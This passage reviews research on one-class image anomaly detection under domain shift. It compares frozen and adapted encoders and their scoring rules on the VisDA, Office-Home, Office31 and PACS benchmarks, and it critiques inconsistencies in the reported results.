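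Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest normal images, and Reiss and Hoshen use $k = 2$. They argue that in a network trained to classify ImageNet, the direction of a feature vector indicates what an image shows and its length indicates the classifier's confidence. In a CIFAR-10 test with birds as the normal class, they found that length didn't distinguish normal images from anomalies.

A distance score depends on the length of the feature vectors, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose rendered buses have average features of $(4, 0)$, a photograph of a bus has $(8, 1)$, and a photograph of a horse has $(3, 3)$. The bus is 4.12 from the average and the horse is 3.16, so a distance score treats the bus as more anomalous. Cosine similarity ranks them correctly, with 0.99 for the bus and 0.71 for the horse. A similar effect could explain the frozen encoders' low scores on vehicles, but Mejri and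 colleagues report only the average for the second scoring rule, so this explanation is untested.

On VisDA, this approach scored 74.4% with a frozen encoder. The encoder is almost certainly ResNet-50, because the results list ResNet-50 as the main encoder and CLIP only as the clustering encoder, and Deep SVDD's matching zero-shot score of 53.45% is exactly the frozen ResNet-50's average.

Changing the scoring rule improved the frozen ResNet-50 by 21 points without any training or target photographs. Unsupervised adaptation improved Deep SVDD by only 12.7 points over training on renderings. With the better rule, the frozen ResNet-50 overtakes frozen CLIP and comes within 1.2 points of the adapted Deep SVDD.

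This puts CLIP at a disadvantage in the original comparison, where it was probably scored by distance from a centre, like the frozen ResNet-50. CLIP learned by comparing the directions of image and text vectors, so a score based on direction should suit it. But there is no VisDA result for frozen CLIP with nearest neighbours, and switching to them could help CLIP much less than it helped ResNet-50.

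Tests without a domain shift suggest that both parts of the new rule help. *PANDA* (2020) reports an AUROC of 96.2% on CIFAR-10 with nearest neighbours and 94.2% with the distance from the centre. Reiss and Hoshen raised a frozen ResNet-152 from 92.5% to 95.8%, also on CIFAR-10, by ignoring the length of the feature vectors. These gains are smaller than the 21 points on VisDA, but the CIFAR-10 detectors had much less room to improve. Ignoring length closed 44% of the gap to a perfect score on CIFAR-10, close to the 45% that the full change of rule closed on VisDA.

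### What adaptation adds to a stronger detector

These results and those for the trained CLIP encoder in Mejri's thesis give three versions of the same comparison on VisDA. The last row is less certain because the thesis may use a different CLIP model from the one used for the frozen result.

| Encoder and scoring | Frozen (%) | Trained on renderings (%) | Adapted (%) | Gain over the better unadapted version (points) |
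|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Deep SVDD | 53.5 | 62.8 | 75.5 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50, mean-shifted contrastive | 74.4 | 72.9 | 81.1 | 6.7 |
| CLIP, Deep SVDD | 72.1 | 81.9 | 85.9 | 4.0 |

Adaptation helped in all three cases, which is good evidence that unlabelled target images contain useful information. The gains shrank as the starting detector improved, even as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Adaptation removed 34% of that distance in the first row, 26% in the second and 22% in the third.

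The CLIP encoder trained only on renderings scored 81.9%, slightly above the oracle's 81.7%, even though the oracle had target labels. These results therefore don't support the claim that adaptation is necessary. An operator with a ResNet-50 and Deep SVDD would gain more from replacing the encoder than from collecting target images. Adaptation is still worth trying afterwards, but it is unclear how much it would add to a detector that combined CLIP with the better scoring rule.

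Training on source images added more than nine points in both Deep SVDD rows but lowered the mean-shifted contrastive method's score by 1.5 points. In Reiss and Hoshen's tests without a shift, the same kind of training raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 95.8% to 97.2%. The 1.5-point loss on VisDA is small enough to be chance, but it shows that an improvement on source images may not carry over to the target.

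### Office-Home and Office31

Office-Home contains 15,588 images of 65 categories in four styles, according to *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026). Yang and colleagues, who developed IRAD, made a one-class test from the clip art and product pictures, using ten categories with enough images in both styles. They gave IRAD ten normal target images. Mejri and colleagues follow this protocol and also use ten categories from Office31.

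The paper reports the unsupervised method's results twice, in the main comparison and in the comparison of clustering methods and alignment losses. The last two columns show both sets.

| Source and target | Trained on source only (%) | MsRA (%) | Few-shot version (%) | Unsupervised, main comparison (%) | Unsupervised, later tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to products | 77.6 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
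| Products to clip art | 64.2 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 68.5 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| Amazon to webcam | 70.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 |

In the main comparison, the few-shot version and the unsupervised method each score higher in two of the four directions, and both Office31 margins are under one point. With the later results, the unsupervised method would lead in three directions, but on the shift from products to clip art it would trail the few-shot version by 7.9 points instead of 3.3.

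The differences between the two sets remain unexplained. For Amazon to webcam, however, both list the same spread of 7.52 points but different averages, so one of those averages may be a copying error.

The captions describe averages and standard deviations over ten runs, but the published spreads don't show how much results vary between runs. The ±9.80 beside the unsupervised method's VisDA average is exactly the standard deviation of its 12 class scores, so it measures how much the classes differ.

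The test sets are also small. Office-Home averages only about 60 images per category in each style, although the ten chosen categories probably have more. With 60 normal images and 540 anomalies, an AUROC near 75% for a single category has a standard error of about three points, not counting variation from training.

The gains over source-only training are much larger than these uncertainties. Adaptation helped most where the source detector had failed. For example, with webcam pictures as the source and Amazon pictures as the target, the unsupervised method raised the score for bookcases from 35.8% to 91.2%.

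Few-shot adaptation was less likely to lower performance than unsupervised adaptation. Of the 40 Office tests, the few-shot version scored below source-only training in four and the unsupervised method in seven. The few-shot version never lost more than 7.4 points, while the unsupervised method's largest loss was from 97.5% to 85.7%, on bicycles from clip art to products. On VisDA, the few-shot version improved every class, while the unsupervised method did worse on cars and trucks. Verified images prevent the unsupervised method's worst mistake, treating the wrong group of images as normal. For an operator with one product, avoiding this mistake may matter more than a few points of average AUROC.

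Earlier results on the same task show that comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Yang and colleagues reported that IRAD beat every competing method, including Deep SVDD, in 18 of 20 Office-Home experiments. In Mejri and colleagues' table, Deep SVDD trained only on source images beats IRAD in nine of 20. The table gives IRAD's scores to one decimal place and Deep SVDD's to two, which suggests that Mejri and colleagues copied the IRAD scores from earlier work and ran Deep SVDD themselves. Their Deep SVDD also starts from a pretrained ResNet-50, which may make it a stronger baseline than the version Yang and colleagues tested.

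### PACS

On PACS, with photographs as the source, the unsupervised method beat GNL on art, cartoons and sketches. MsRA, with ten normal target images, did best on art.

The comparison is uneven because GNL trains without target images. The unsupervised method's better results show that these images help when they are available, but an operator who can't collect any can still use GNL.

GNL is also a fairly weak baseline. Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on 12 pairs of datasets, including brain scans, skin images and street scenes. Its average AUROC fell from 77.9% on familiar styles to 58.2% on new ones. RD4AD, the detector GNL builds on, fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, so GNL's special training added only 0.6 points under a shift. Mirzaei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but GNL's results on PACS in its original study were also modest.

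PACS may be a harder test than Office-Home because its styles differ more from one another. *RADAR* (2026) compares the distances between domains in pretrained features with the distances caused by corrupting ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The distances in Office-Home are similar to those at levels 1 and 3, and the distances in PACS are similar to those at levels 3 and 5. A method that works across Office-Home's clip art and product pictures could therefore still fail on the sketches in PACS.

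The one-class version of PACS also uses completely different objects as anomalies instead of small flaws, as *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (2024) points out. Results on it are therefore as uninformative about industrial inspection as results on VisDA.

### Replications and newer encoders

No other team appears to have repeated the VisDA comparison. The University of Luxembourg's record of the paper by Mejri and colleagues lists it as a conference submission and preprint, with no citations in OpenCitations, a database that can miss some. An independent check is more important than usual because the Office results are inconsistent.

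The comparison also includes only one frozen model newer than ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-B/32, which is much smaller than the CLIP models that Adaloglou and colleagues tested in 2023. It does not include a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3. Mejri's thesis uses DINOv2 for clustering, where it did worse than CLIP, but choosing a cluster of normal photographs is a different task from scoring photographs against renderings.

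Results on other datasets suggest that a newer encoder could change the ranking, but would not always improve detection. In tests without a domain shift, Reiss and Hoshen raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 95.7% by replacing a frozen ResNet with a vision transformer. On the engine blades of AeBAD-S, DINOv3 did better than CLIP but DINOv2 did worse, before Cao, Nghiem and colleagues applied any correction. Those blades have small defects, and the detector reconstructs patch features, so the order could be different for whole objects in VisDA.

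The nearest equivalent with newer encoders comes from classification. In universal domain adaptation, the source has many labelled classes, and either domain may have classes the other lacks. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (2023) froze encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 and trained only the classifier on top. It also introduced a method that transfers CLIP's knowledge to the classifier and automatically adjusts the temperature of its predictions, which made unknown classes easier to detect. The paper presents this simple approach as a new baseline. A model can therefore adapt to a new domain without retraining its encoder, whereas Mejri and colleagues retrain their ResNet-50. A one-class detector has no labelled classes to train such a classifier on, but it could keep CLIP frozen and use the target photographs in CLIP's largest cluster as extra normal references. Comparing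 this detector with the unsupervised method, which uses the same unlabelled images, would show how much of that method's gain comes from the images and how much from the training.
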